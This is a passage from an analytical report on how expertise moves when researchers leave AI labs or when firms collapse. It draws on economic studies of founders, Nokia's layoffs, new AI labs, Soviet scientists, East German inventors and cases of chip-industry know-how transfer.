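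### Know-how that reduces the need for chips

Some know-how is useless without a large cluster. An engineer who can keep 16,000 chips working through several failures a day has little use for that skill at a lab with 100 chips, where a part may fail once in several weeks. Other know-how is useful because it lets a lab manage with fewer chips.

In December 2024, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, about an eleventh of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the Llama model at most tasks. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run cost about $5.6m, not counting earlier research and experiments. Princeton's 300 chips could in principle have done the same run in a little over a year.

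The saving came from several methods used together. DeepSeek divided the model into many specialised parts and used only a few for each word, so 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters were active at a time. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process than the usual 16-bit ones. It also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while waiting for data from each other. Each of these methods can go wrong. If a few parts of the model get too much of the work, the others learn little, and rounding errors in 8-bit arithmetic can build up until training fails. DeepSeek published its solutions in some detail, but a team trying to copy them would still benefit from someone who had made such a system work.

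Knowing which experiments failed also saves chips, and a poor lab gains most from this in relative terms. Such a lab might be able to afford only one large test a year, so one warning could keep it from wasting the whole year's budget.

The savings are largest for a lab that doesn't train a model from scratch. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues started with a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and taught it to reason through problems at length. They gathered 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and free of errors. Training on those took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model then solved 15 of 30 problems from a hard mathematics contest. It solved 11 when trained on 1,000 randomly picked questions and 16 when trained on all 59,000. The test is small, but it suggests that the 1,000 carefully chosen questions worked nearly as well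 as the full set.

A displaced researcher who knows how to choose such data could be useful to a university group or a start-up with very few chips of its own. Either would still depend on richer labs. The *s1* team needed someone else's model to start from, and trained it on worked answers written by one of Google's models.

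## New labs founded by displaced researchers

A displaced researcher can also start her own lab. She can bring in former colleagues and use methods they all know, which avoids some of the losses of joining an unfamiliar team. But she has no data centre or revenue, so she needs investors from the start.

### When an employer runs short of money

US Census records offer the best evidence on whether struggling companies produce founders. In *Destructive Creation at Work*, Babina (2019) linked the accounts of public companies to wage records from 25 states and the District of Columbia to see where each employee worked next. The records don't show who owns a company, so she counted people as founders if, three years later, they were among the five highest earners at a company less than three years old. This includes some early employees, who can also bring know-how with them. On average, 1.5%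 of a public company's employees counted as founders by this measure.

A simple comparison of failing and healthy companies would be misleading, because a company may be failing precisely because its best people have left. Babina instead used sudden slumps, in which an industry's sales shrank over two years and its share prices fell by more than 30%. Within each slump, she compared companies that had borrowed heavily beforehand with companies that had borrowed less:

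share of staff who become founders = a × (earlier debt × slump) + b × earlier debt + other factors

If a company had one standard deviation more debt before an industry slump, the share of its staff who became founders was 21% higher, or about 1.8% instead of 1.5%. This estimate accounts for anything that affected the whole industry that year. The more indebted companies had not been producing extra founders before the slumps, and debt made no difference during industry booms.

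Babina thinks this happens because a company short of money has to drop good projects, and the people who know those projects pursue them elsewhere. Departures to start-ups in the same broad sector rose by 41%, about twice the overall increase. The effect was larger in high technology and services, where much of a company's value lies in what its staff know, and she found none in manufacturing or retail. It came mainly from states less willing to enforce non-competes. Start-ups founded by well-paid staff who had left heavily indebted employers also added jobs faster than other founders' start-ups and were less likely to close.

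Her data did not cover California or Massachusetts. California's ban on non-competes should make the effect stronger there, but engineers in Silicon Valley also have many established companies to join.

Babina estimates that financial distress eliminated 11.3 of every 100 jobs at a company, and that start-ups founded by its former staff created 3.8 jobs, about a third as many. The share of people who lost their jobs and found work at these start-ups may differ, because distressed companies also shrank by hiring fewer people, and the data don't separate layoffs from resignations.

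Research from Norway and Sweden also found that a severe crisis at someone's employer nearly doubled the chance that they would go into business for themselves, according to a review by Rouvinen and colleagues.

### When an employer spends more on research

Founders also come from companies that are doing well. In *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, Babina and Howell used similar records from 31 states, again without California and Massachusetts. When a company doubled its research spending, the share of its staff who left to join founding teams rose by 8.4%. Moves to established companies did not change. They again found an effect on founding when they looked only at spending changes that came from tax credits, which are less likely to reflect a new opportunity that attracts both companies and founders.

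These founders tended to start companies outside their old employer's industry. Babina and Howell suggest that research produces some ideas a company doesn't want because they are too far from its main business, and that the company lets staff leave with them. In 2006, for example, two employees left Google to apply its AI methods to pricing farm insurance. Patented ideas did not lead to extra start-ups, which suggests that companies kept the ideas they valued.

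A rise of one standard deviation in debt before a slump therefore had more than twice the effect of a similar rise in research spending. But slumps that severe affected only about 3% of the workplaces Babina studied in a given year, while research budgets change all the time. Babina and Howell calculate that larger-than-usual increases in research spending accounted for 7.7% of the employee-founded start-ups in their data. Slumps probably accounted for less than 1%, since they raised founding by about a fifth and affected so few workplaces.

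For AI, this suggests that growing labs will normally produce more founders than failing ones. However, people who leave a failing lab may be more likely to compete with it directly, because they are taking over work it wanted to do but could not afford.

### Nokia's start-ups

Nokia's decline offers more detail on what displaced specialists build. *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) followed about 11,800 people who left Nokia in Finland around seven rounds of layoffs between 2009 and 2012. It compared them with people of similar age, education, experience and location who left other firms at about the same time.

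Three years later, about 9% of the Nokia staff with degrees were running their own businesses, compared with 3% to 4% of similar graduates from other firms. Nokia staff without degrees were no more likely to start a business than similar people from other firms. Despite their higher rate of self-employment, the Nokia graduates' incomes still fell further than those of the comparison group.

Some of them had help from Bridge, a programme that Nokia started in 2011 to support people it was laying off. Besides retraining and help finding a job, Nokia offered each founder a grant of €10,000 to €25,000, for up to four founders per company, and took no shares in return. A local Nokia team judged the business plans, and founders had to promise to work full-time on the company for at least a year.

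Before Bridge, Nokia graduates were already 3.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to start a business. Afterwards the gap was 5.4 points. The 1.9-point increase is too imprecise to rule out chance, and most of the gap existed before the grants. Nokia's severance pay, worth 6 to 18 months' salary, may explain some of it.

More than 400 Finnish companies started through Bridge, but Barrios-Fernández and colleagues estimate that only about 60 of them would not have started without it. The grants in Finland totaled €10.6m, or about €177,000 for each additional company.

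Researchers disagree about how well Nokia's start-ups did. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues found the companies' performance ordinary, while Rouvinen and colleagues found unusually fast sales growth.

| | Barrios-Fernández and colleagues | Rouvinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | About 11,800 who left around layoffs, 2009–2012 | All 22,344 who left, 2008–2014, including those who moved when Nokia sold or outsourced their unit |
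| Nokia start-ups | 362 | 427 |
| Comparison | Start-ups by people displaced from other firms, and all new Finnish firms | Start-ups by people who left nine other large technology companies |
| Period | Eight years | Three years |
| Survival | Lower than the comparison firms | Lower than the comparison firms |
| Sales | About the same by the eighth year | Grew 16% faster, or 50% faster if the founders had worked in research and similar jobs |

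The 16% figure is weak evidence because it doesn't reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The 50% figure does, but it covers a general category of "other" senior employees as well as senior research and planning staff. Rouvinen and colleagues also measured growth only among companies that lasted three years. About 80% of Nokia's start-ups did, compared with 88% of the others, so the Nokia average may look better partly because more of the weak companies had dropped out.

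The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues found that Nokia's start-ups had lower sales than other new firms in their early years but caught up later. A company that starts smaller and catches up must grow faster in between, and a three-year study would pick up that faster growth. If so, experience at Nokia helped founders recover from a slow start but did not make their companies larger in the end.

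Neither study found that Nokia's start-ups created more jobs than comparable companies, on average. After eight years, the survivors had just over four employees each, and fewer than 3% had more than 40. However, start-ups in Nokia's own industry survived as often as their competitors, a small sign that know-how is worth more in a familiar industry. Rouvinen and colleagues also cite Møen's research on Norsk Data, a Norwegian computer maker that failed to adapt to the personal computer. Companies founded by its former staff did, if anything, slightly worse than other spin-offs.

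Most displaced AI researchers who start companies will probably start modest ones. About 30% of the Finnish companies in the Bridge programme offered consulting and other professional services, which need little capital. A researcher who has trained frontier models could easily make a living advising banks on how to use them, and would then have little reason to train new ones.

### How today's new AI labs began

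A few people who left frontier companies have tried to build new frontier labs. The table lists the main cases, with investment figures from company announcements and press reports.

| Lab | Where the founders had worked | First large investment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI | $124m in 2021 | Among the leading labs by 2026 |
| Mistral, 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta | €105m in 2023 | First open-weight model within months |
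| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | $1bn in 2024 | No model by January 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | $2bn in 2025 | First large model in July 2026 |

None of these labs came out of a failing company. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traced the careers of about 60 leading figures in AI and found that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety. OpenAI was growing at the time, and the departing staff had good jobs there. They included Dario Amodei, its head of research, Jared Kaplan, who had worked out its scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the lead author of its GPT-3 paper. Know-how survives best when a large part of an experienced team moves together, as happened here.

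Mistral's founders also left by choice, in the months after ChatGPT made investors eager to fund language models. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Lample had worked on large language models and Lacroix on training them efficiently, so they could build capable models with a relatively small budget.

Of these founders, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence came closest to being forced out. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he voted with its board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then supported Altman's return. He left six months later. Mira Murati, who had briefly stood in for Altman, resigned in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines. Both had reasons to leave beyond a good business opportunity, but neither had lost a job because a company ran out of money. Investors were keen to back them, and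 Safe Superintelligence raised its first $1bn without a product.

Yann LeCun left Meta after clashing with its leaders over the direction of research, and Meta said it planned to work with his new company, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. His new company resembles the start-ups in Babina and Howell's study, whose founders left with ideas their employers did not want to pursue. So does Periodic Labs, where former OpenAI researcher William Fedus is applying AI to science. Yuandong Tian, who co-founded a start-up after Meta cut his job in 2025, is one of the few founders whom a leading AI company laid off.

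Founding a frontier lab is harder than Anthropic's success can make it look. The founders of Inflection and Character.AI also came from leading labs and raised large sums, but most of them went to Microsoft or Google within three years. Anthropic also started when training was much cheaper. GPT-3's final training run in 2020 cost about $5m, according to outside estimates. Axios reported that by late 2025, training a frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

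### Founders who went back

Thinking Machines' early team included Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had led post-training for GPT-4o at OpenAI. In post-training, engineers teach a model that has already learned from a large amount of text to follow instructions and give useful answers. The team also included Sam Schoenholz, who had led the work on making GPT-4o run efficiently, and John Schulman, who had done much to develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Fletcher and Khan point out that this put much of the hands-on knowledge behind one of OpenAI's best models in a single new company.

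*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left the startup and returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. Murati told staff that she had fired Zoph. OpenAI said that it had been planning for weeks to hire him and that he had already told Murati he might leave. At least two more researchers left the same week, one for OpenAI, and another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta.

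Kahn and Goldman give several likely reasons. Established companies can pay more in cash, and their shares are easier to sell. They are also the chip makers' most important customers, so researchers at a new lab may have to wait for computing power that a larger one could provide immediately. Some staff were frustrated that Thinking Machines had no clear plan for its products. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with people at the lab thought money mattered most, and also suggested that OpenAI wanted to hurt the lab's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

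OpenAI got back people who knew its methods and had since learned how another lab worked. Know-how that had spread to a new actor thus partly returned to the old one in about 15 months. In a similar but smaller case, Kyle Kosic left OpenAI in 2023 to help found Elon Musk's xAI and went back a year later, according to Fletcher and Khan.

Six months after these people left, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as trained from scratch, so the lab still had enough people who could manage a large training run. The lab admitted that Inkling was not the best model available (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026) and aimed it at companies that want to adapt a model to their own needs. It is unknown how much better the model would have been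 if the founding team had stayed.

The lab's experience suggests that a new actor can keep useful know-how after losing several of the people who brought it. This probably depends largely on how long they stay. These founders stayed about a year, long enough to set up training methods and teach them to colleagues. If they had left after two months, the lab might have kept much less.

### If the money disappears too

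A crash would free more potential founders, but it would also reduce the funding available to them. After the dot-com bubble burst, US venture capital investment fell by about four-fifths between 2000 and 2002, according to the industry's trade association. Yet Babina notes that Americans founded 471,000 companies with employees in 2001, only slightly fewer than the 482,000 founded in 2000.

The number of new companies held up because hardly any of them depended on venture capital. Only about 0.1% of new American firms ever receive it, and the average start-up in Babina's study had 11 employees in its first year. She concedes that an employee is unlikely to start another General Motors when General Motors is short of cash, but says that starting a high-technology company takes little capital. That was true of most software companies in her data, but a frontier AI lab now needs so much equipment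 that its capital needs are more like a car maker's.

Her results also suggest that it matters whether one lab fails or many do. An industry slump did not, on its own, change how many people left to found companies. The number rose at the companies that had borrowed most, while others in the same industry were in better shape. If one overstretched AI lab had to cut good projects while investors still had money, its staff could probably find backers for some of those projects, but if every lab lost its funding at once, investors would be turning down start-ups too.

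Founders' own savings would also be less help in a crash. Nokia was in decline but could still afford severance pay and grants, and people who leave a thriving lab may have valuable shares to sell. The staff of a bankrupt lab would have worthless shares and might be owed wages. Much of what an AI researcher knew could also be out of date by the time they founded a lab, since the flow of founders in Babina's data peaked three years after a slump.

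The market fall of late 2026 has not yet cut off funding for well-known founders. Thinking Machines released another model on 6 November, the day after the worst of the selling, according to 孙 (2026), in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, on the Chinese news site Sina. The lab has been in talks to raise at least $1bn at a valuation of at least $40bn, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That is more than three times its value in July 2025, though it was reportedly discussing $50bn late that year. Jeff Dean's new company has raised more than $1bn. But these founders are among the most famous people in the field, and an engineer who spent five years fixing hardware faults at a failed lab could not expect the same treatment from investors.

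A crash would lower the price of computing power, one of a new lab's main costs. Meta's final training run for its largest Llama 3 model would have cost about $62m at $2 per chip-hour. If a glut of chips halved that price, a team could repeat the run for about $31m, plus the cost of its experiments. Better methods, such as DeepSeek's, might reduce the bill much further. A dozen displaced specialists with a patient investor could therefore build a capable model a few years behind the frontier. To catch up with the leaders, they would need to raise sums like those Anthropic and Thinking Machines raised in good times.

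## Weapons scientists, inventors and chip engineers after earlier collapses

A foreign government or company may still pay displaced specialists who cannot find investors at home. Western governments worried about this when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and thousands of weapons scientists stopped earning a living wage. East Germany had dissolved the year before. In 2009, two large technology companies, Qimonda and Nortel, became insolvent, and many of their engineers had to look for work. Enough time has passed since these collapses to see where much of the know-how went and how long it took to become useful.

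### Where Soviet scientists went

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* Scientists in some former Soviet republics earned as little as $7 a month. Governments feared that impoverished weapons experts would sell their skills to hostile states, especially Iran and North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association.

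Many leading scientists took good posts in the United States and Europe, and thousands of others gave up science altogether (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). Carrigan (2007) wrote in *Learning to build the bomb* that the feared mass exodus to hostile states never happened, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were running nuclear weapons programmes and presumably needed experts.

The know-how that moved in bulk therefore went mainly to rich countries that already had strong science, where it was still useful. Ganguli, an economist, found that after a Russian scientist moved to the United States, citations to that person's Soviet-era papers, which had been in print for years, rose compared with citations to similar papers by scientists who had stayed. The effect seems to have been larger in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics.

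Some weapons know-how may have reached hostile states through individuals. The best-known case is that of Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. According to a 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency and later commentary, he taught Iranians about fast-acting detonators. Danilenko said he was not a nuclear scientist.

Know-how also spread through foreigners who came to Russia to learn. Parrish and Robinson (2000) called this "brain drain through training" and noted that Russia had closed a course for Iranian students at a St Petersburg technical university in 1998 on security grounds. According to Carrigan, Russia had nonetheless trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003. She argued that countries that built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad, and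 almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Five heads of South African laboratories, for instance, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Carrigan may have undercounted secret recruitment, which is hard to detect, but the successful programmes did not depend on it.

Working on nuclear weapons for North Korea was illegal for a Russian scientist and meant moving to a poor, isolated country, whereas training language models is an ordinary job that companies in many pleasant cities will pay for. The small number of Soviet defectors is therefore weak evidence that few AI researchers would go abroad. The visitors are a more relevant precedent, because foreign staff can take home what they learn at a lab even if none of its domestic staff leave.

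### What the aid programmes paid for

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Between 1994 and 2012 it spent more than $860m on about 2,760 projects with 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *International Science and Technology Center* (2013). That is less than $12,000 per participant. The projects included work on vaccines, reactor safety and reducing aircraft drag.

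The centre let scientists stay at their weapons institutes. An early assessment, the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), found that grants covered about half of a typical researcher's time. At Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, about 1,200 scientists had such grants. They kept their jobs and colleagues, and some probably went on doing weapons work for Russia in the rest of their time. The donors accepted this because they wanted to stop scientists from selling their expertise to someone else.

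Donors also had trouble telling who was dangerous. American rules called for 60% of the staff on an ISTC project to have weapons experience. A sister programme run by the US Department of Energy fell well short of that share. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), examined 97 of the programme's projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid had never claimed any weapons experience. Among them, 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit young people, so the programme may have enlarged the group it was meant to support.

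Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to find out whether such grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile states. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth, 21%, said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Among scientists who had received a Western grant the figure was 12%, compared with 25% among those who had not. (Half the sample had received grants, so these two figures should average about 18.5%. The lecture that gives all three does not explain the difference.)

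Ball concluded that the programmes worked. The survey supports this only weakly, because scientists who received Western grants may already have had Western friends and better prospects. The nuclear ministry also refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed most of the people who had designed nuclear bombs. Considering a move is also very different from making one, and if a fifth of Russia's scientists had seriously looked for work in those four countries, somebody would have noticed.

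### Grants that kept scientists in research

Stronger evidence comes from a private programme for ordinary scientists. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, roughly a year's salary at the time, to more than 26,000 researchers in the former Soviet Union. Researchers were eligible if they had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988, were poor enough, and promised to keep doing research. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) uses the 1988 cutoff to compare eligible scientists whose earliest qualifying article came out that year with nearly identical scientists who had published theirs in 1987, just too early to count.

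Crossing the eligibility line raised the chance of receiving a grant by only about 15 percentage points, because many eligible scientists did not apply and some records were wrong. She therefore divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in grant rates, much as Di Addario and colleagues did with patents and hiring.

She estimated that a grant raised the chance of still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of 50%. The gap between the two groups was only about 6 points (6 ÷ 15 = 40%), so a small error in it would change the estimate a lot. Still, a simpler comparison of the same kind of scientists also found that eligible scientists published more. The published version, Ganguli (2017), reports that grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and had long-lasting effects.

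The grant's effect on staying in science appeared only outside Moscow. Scientists in the capital had other sources of money and better jobs to go to, so $500 made less difference to whether they stayed in research. But among Muscovites who kept publishing, the grant cut the emigration rate by 32 percentage points. A second grant, which gave $1,000 to the assistants of top scientists, seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate, perhaps because it kept the leaders productive enough to get a post abroad.

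Displaced AI researchers would be more like the Muscovites in their choice of jobs, and supporting them would cost far more. The $500 grants came to about $13m in all, and such small sums worked in 1993 because scientists had almost nothing else. Paying just 1,000 AI researchers $300,000 each for a year would cost $300m, and many could earn more elsewhere unless a crash had also left few other jobs.

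### Why experts were not enough

Hiring a weapons scientist would not have given a hostile state a weapon quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb if designers stopped work and trained no successors. They recounted in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner expected the design work to be simple and so advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory in the Second World War. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

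Other countries then struggled to copy what Los Alamos had done. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, compared several cases:

- The Soviet Union had detailed plans from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, but took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project.
- Britain had Fuchs himself, along with others who had worked at Los Alamos, and still had to develop its own version of the design. It tested its first bomb in 1952.
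- Pakistan reportedly received a Chinese bomb design in 1982 and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, with little effect on how soon it had a bomb of its own.
- Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed.

These delays also had other causes. The Soviet Union had to build an entire industry to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even if all the American bomb's designers had moved to Russia. Livermore's staff deliberately tried designs unlike those of Los Alamos. Dennis himself concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme down but doesn't stop it.

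Biological weapons show more clearly how hard it is to move know-how, because the raw materials are much easier to get. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued from the Soviet and American programmes that having the right information and experts does not guarantee success. Her later book, based partly on two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, describes what happened when the two governments moved work from one site or team to another. Both governments suffered long delays and repeated failures, although their old and new sites could share documents and staff (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble after moving its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

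She attributes much of this to management. Soviet secrecy and rigid central planning made staff follow the approved procedure even when it didn't work, and some faked their results. Yet the Soviet Union eventually produced anthrax by the hundreds of tonnes. Bad organisation made the knowledge slow and expensive to transfer, but a state with enough patience and money could still transfer it.

Sometimes the missing knowledge was very simple. Iran's engineers had all the parts for their uranium centrifuges, but many of the machines flew apart. They eventually discovered that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning more than 60,000 times a minute. An experienced visitor could have told them to wear gloves. Carrigan thinks the problem probably delayed them by weeks.

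A displaced AI researcher could pass on many such tips, and her new colleagues could check most of them quickly by training a small model. Weapons designers could not test a bomb that quickly. AI know-how should therefore transfer faster than weapons know-how, especially since anyone can download working code. The largest training runs are an exception because few labs can afford to practise them.

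Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. When PCR was new, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now the laboratory can buy a machine. The same may happen with AI know-how as engineers build it into shared software, so a state or company that waits a few years may no longer need the person it once wanted to hire.

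### East German inventors after 1990

East Germany's inventors faced few of the obstacles that Russian scientists met abroad. They could move freely, spoke the same language as their new employers and lived a few hours' drive from some of the world's best engineering companies. Hünermund and Hipp (2025), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, searched the patents of reunified Germany up to 2000 for 25,218 people who had patented in East Germany in 1989 or 1990. Almost every organisation these people had worked for had closed or been rebuilt, so nearly all of them needed a new employer to keep inventing.

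Only about 1,700 people, or 6.7%, patented again. About 27% of these did so from West Germany. Large companies such as Siemens, Bosch and BASF hired many of them, as did universities and public research institutes. Nearly two-thirds of the former academic inventors moved to the private sector.

By comparison, an East German inventor in the 1980s had more than a 15% chance of patenting again even eight years after the last patent. The drop after 1990 may overstate how much skill was wasted. East German employees could earn a bonus of up to two months' salary for a patent, which probably encouraged many small inventions that a West German company would not have paid to protect. The researchers also had to match people mainly by name and field, so they may have missed some. Inventors who stopped patenting might still have been using their skills in factories.

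Inventors from fields where East Germany had stolen more Western technology were slightly more likely to patent again. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran informants inside West German companies and passed their reports to state laboratories. Hünermund and Hipp counted the reports for each industry, relative to its output. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised an inventor's chance of patenting again by 0.6 percentage points, or 9% of the average. They argue that these inventors were more useful to Western employers because they already knew something about Western technology.

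However, the Stasi chose its targets deliberately and may have spied most on industries that were about to grow. To avoid this problem, the researchers predicted the flow of reports in two ways, one using informants who were already active in 1970 and the other using the sudden loss of productive informants. Both methods gave about the same answer. But the Stasi had long concentrated on industries such as electronics and chemicals, where West German companies also tend to patent a lot. Inventors in those fields would have had more chances to patent after 1990 even without help from spies.

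Local politics seemed to matter more than espionage. Inventors from districts that voted more heavily for the old ruling party in March 1990 were less likely to patent again. Each standard deviation increase in support for the party was associated with a drop equal to 45% of the average likelihood. Those who did continue were more likely to have moved west. Hünermund and Hipp suggest that people in such districts relied on family and close friends and had few wider contacts who could help them find work.

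This result depends largely on Dresden. The researchers used the fact that people around Dresden and Greifswald could not receive West German television, which had made viewers elsewhere more content with the regime. Dresden was also a centre of East German electronics, and Siemens built a large chip factory there in the 1990s. Inventors there may have kept patenting and stayed in the east because the city had jobs for them.

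The East German case shows that a change of system can waste most of a skilled workforce even when moving is easy. AI researchers should lose less, because most labs use similar software and publish in the same language. But an engineer who has spent years on Google's own chips would have to relearn some things at a company that uses Nvidia's, and more at one that uses Huawei's.

### Qimonda's files and Nortel's engineers

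Siemens's Dresden factory later belonged to Qimonda, a German maker of memory chips that filed for insolvency in January 2009 with about 12,000 staff. Other companies soon bought parts of it. Elpida, a Japanese rival, bought Qimonda's designs for graphics memory and hired some of its engineers to run a design centre in Munich. The Chinese computer company Inspur bought Qimonda's design centre in Xi'an. Elpida and Inspur each gained a working group of engineers who did not have to relocate.

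Qimonda's records took much longer to have an effect. CXMT, a memory-chip company founded in Hefei, China, in 2016, said in 2019 that it had obtained more than ten million of Qimonda's technical documents (2.8 terabytes). It also licensed former Qimonda patents. It began making memory chips in volume in 2019, a decade after Qimonda failed, and by 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest maker.

CXMT relied on more than Qimonda's documents. Qimonda's last designs were several generations old by 2019, so CXMT had to develop them much further. It recruited experienced engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, and local government and state funds gave it enough support to survive billions of dollars in losses. Outsiders cannot tell how many years the files saved. A failed AI lab's records would go out of date much faster, but a buyer could also use them sooner because it could rent chips instead of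 building a factory.

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, had more than 90,000 employees in 2000 and about 30,000 when it filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2009. Most of the recorded evidence about its know-how concerns Western buyers. Ericsson paid $1.13bn for much of its wireless business and took on about 2,500 staff. Ciena, an American company, bought the optical networking business and kept its large research base in Ottawa. A group that included Apple, Microsoft and Ericsson paid $4.5bn for about 6,000 patents.

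The Chinese company Huawei hired individual Nortel scientists. The most important was Wen Tong, a leading wireless researcher who joined in 2009 and later directed Huawei's work on 5G mobile networks. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that about 20 Nortel scientists had joined Huawei, which set up a research centre in Ottawa so they could work there without relocating.

The team's work on polar codes shows what experienced people can add to public knowledge. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published these codes, a new way of correcting errors in transmitted data, in 2009. Tong's team saw their promise early and spent years making them practical, and in 2016 the industry adopted them for part of the 5G standard. Huawei already had more than 40,000 research and development staff in 2009, so it was well able to use the former Nortel scientists' ideas. It might have become a leader in 5G without these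 scientists, though perhaps with different technology.

Nortel may also have lost know-how to hackers, though this is much less certain. Brian Shields, a former security adviser at the company, told the Wall Street Journal in 2012 that hackers had used executives' passwords to copy its documents for almost a decade, and that he had traced them to internet addresses in Shanghai. No court has established who the hackers were or who received the documents, and Huawei denies any involvement. If Shields is right, someone in China had many of Nortel's secrets years before its engineers were looking for work.

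### Engineers recruited from Japan and Taiwan

Asian chip companies have also recruited senior engineers from healthy rivals. Liang Mong-song, a leading researcher at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. Two years later SMIC began producing chips with 14-nanometre technology, two generations ahead of what it could mass-produce when he arrived. This is one of the fastest transfers on record, but SMIC already had factories, customers and thousands of engineers. Liang wrote in 2020 that he had worked with a team of about 2,000.

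Recruits achieved much less where those things were missing. In Wuhan, a new company called HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had run TSMC's research, along with dozens of other TSMC veterans. It ran out of money in 2020 and dismissed its staff the next year, before production had begun. In 2019 the Chinese group Tsinghua Unigroup hired Yukio Sakamoto, who had led Elpida until it went bankrupt in 2012, to build a memory-chip business with Japanese engineers. Unigroup defaulted on its debts a year later and the plan failed.

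Several disputes about such recruits have reached the courts, so it is possible to separate what judges, juries or the companies have settled from what accusers say.

| Source and recipient | Established or admitted | Unproven or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC to SMIC | A California jury found in 2009 that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets. SMIC agreed to pay $200m and hand over shares. | How much the secrets sped up SMIC's progress |
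| Toshiba to SK Hynix | A Tokyo court jailed an engineer in 2015 for taking flash-memory data to the South Korean company, which had paid Toshiba $278m to settle. | SK Hynix's own liability, which no court decided |
| Micron to UMC and Fujian Jinhua | UMC, a Taiwanese company that had hired Micron staff, pleaded guilty in the US in 2020 to trade-secret theft and paid $60m. | The charge that its Chinese partner Jinhua took part. A US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. |
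| Samsung to CXMT | A Seoul court convicted a former Samsung manager in 2025 of leaking memory-chip technology. | Prosecutors' claim later that year that another former employee had copied out hundreds of production steps by hand |

None of these four companies had collapsed when the information was taken. In each case, the people involved had joined or were about to join a competitor. That suggests secrets can leak without a shakeout, though a shakeout could give more people a reason to sell them. Lawsuits also came too late to take the knowledge back. SMIC had been using TSMC's methods for years before the jury's verdict.

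Cutting off equipment worked faster. In October 2018, long before any court had ruled on Jinhua, the US government barred American companies from supplying it. The suppliers' engineers left Jinhua's new factory, and production plans stalled within months. Jinhua had a finished building and a partner that had taken Micron's designs, but it could not make memory chips in volume without American machines. A foreign AI lab that hired frontier researchers would similarly depend on advanced chips, though it might be able to rent them in another country.

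## Foreign AI firms as employers of displaced researchers

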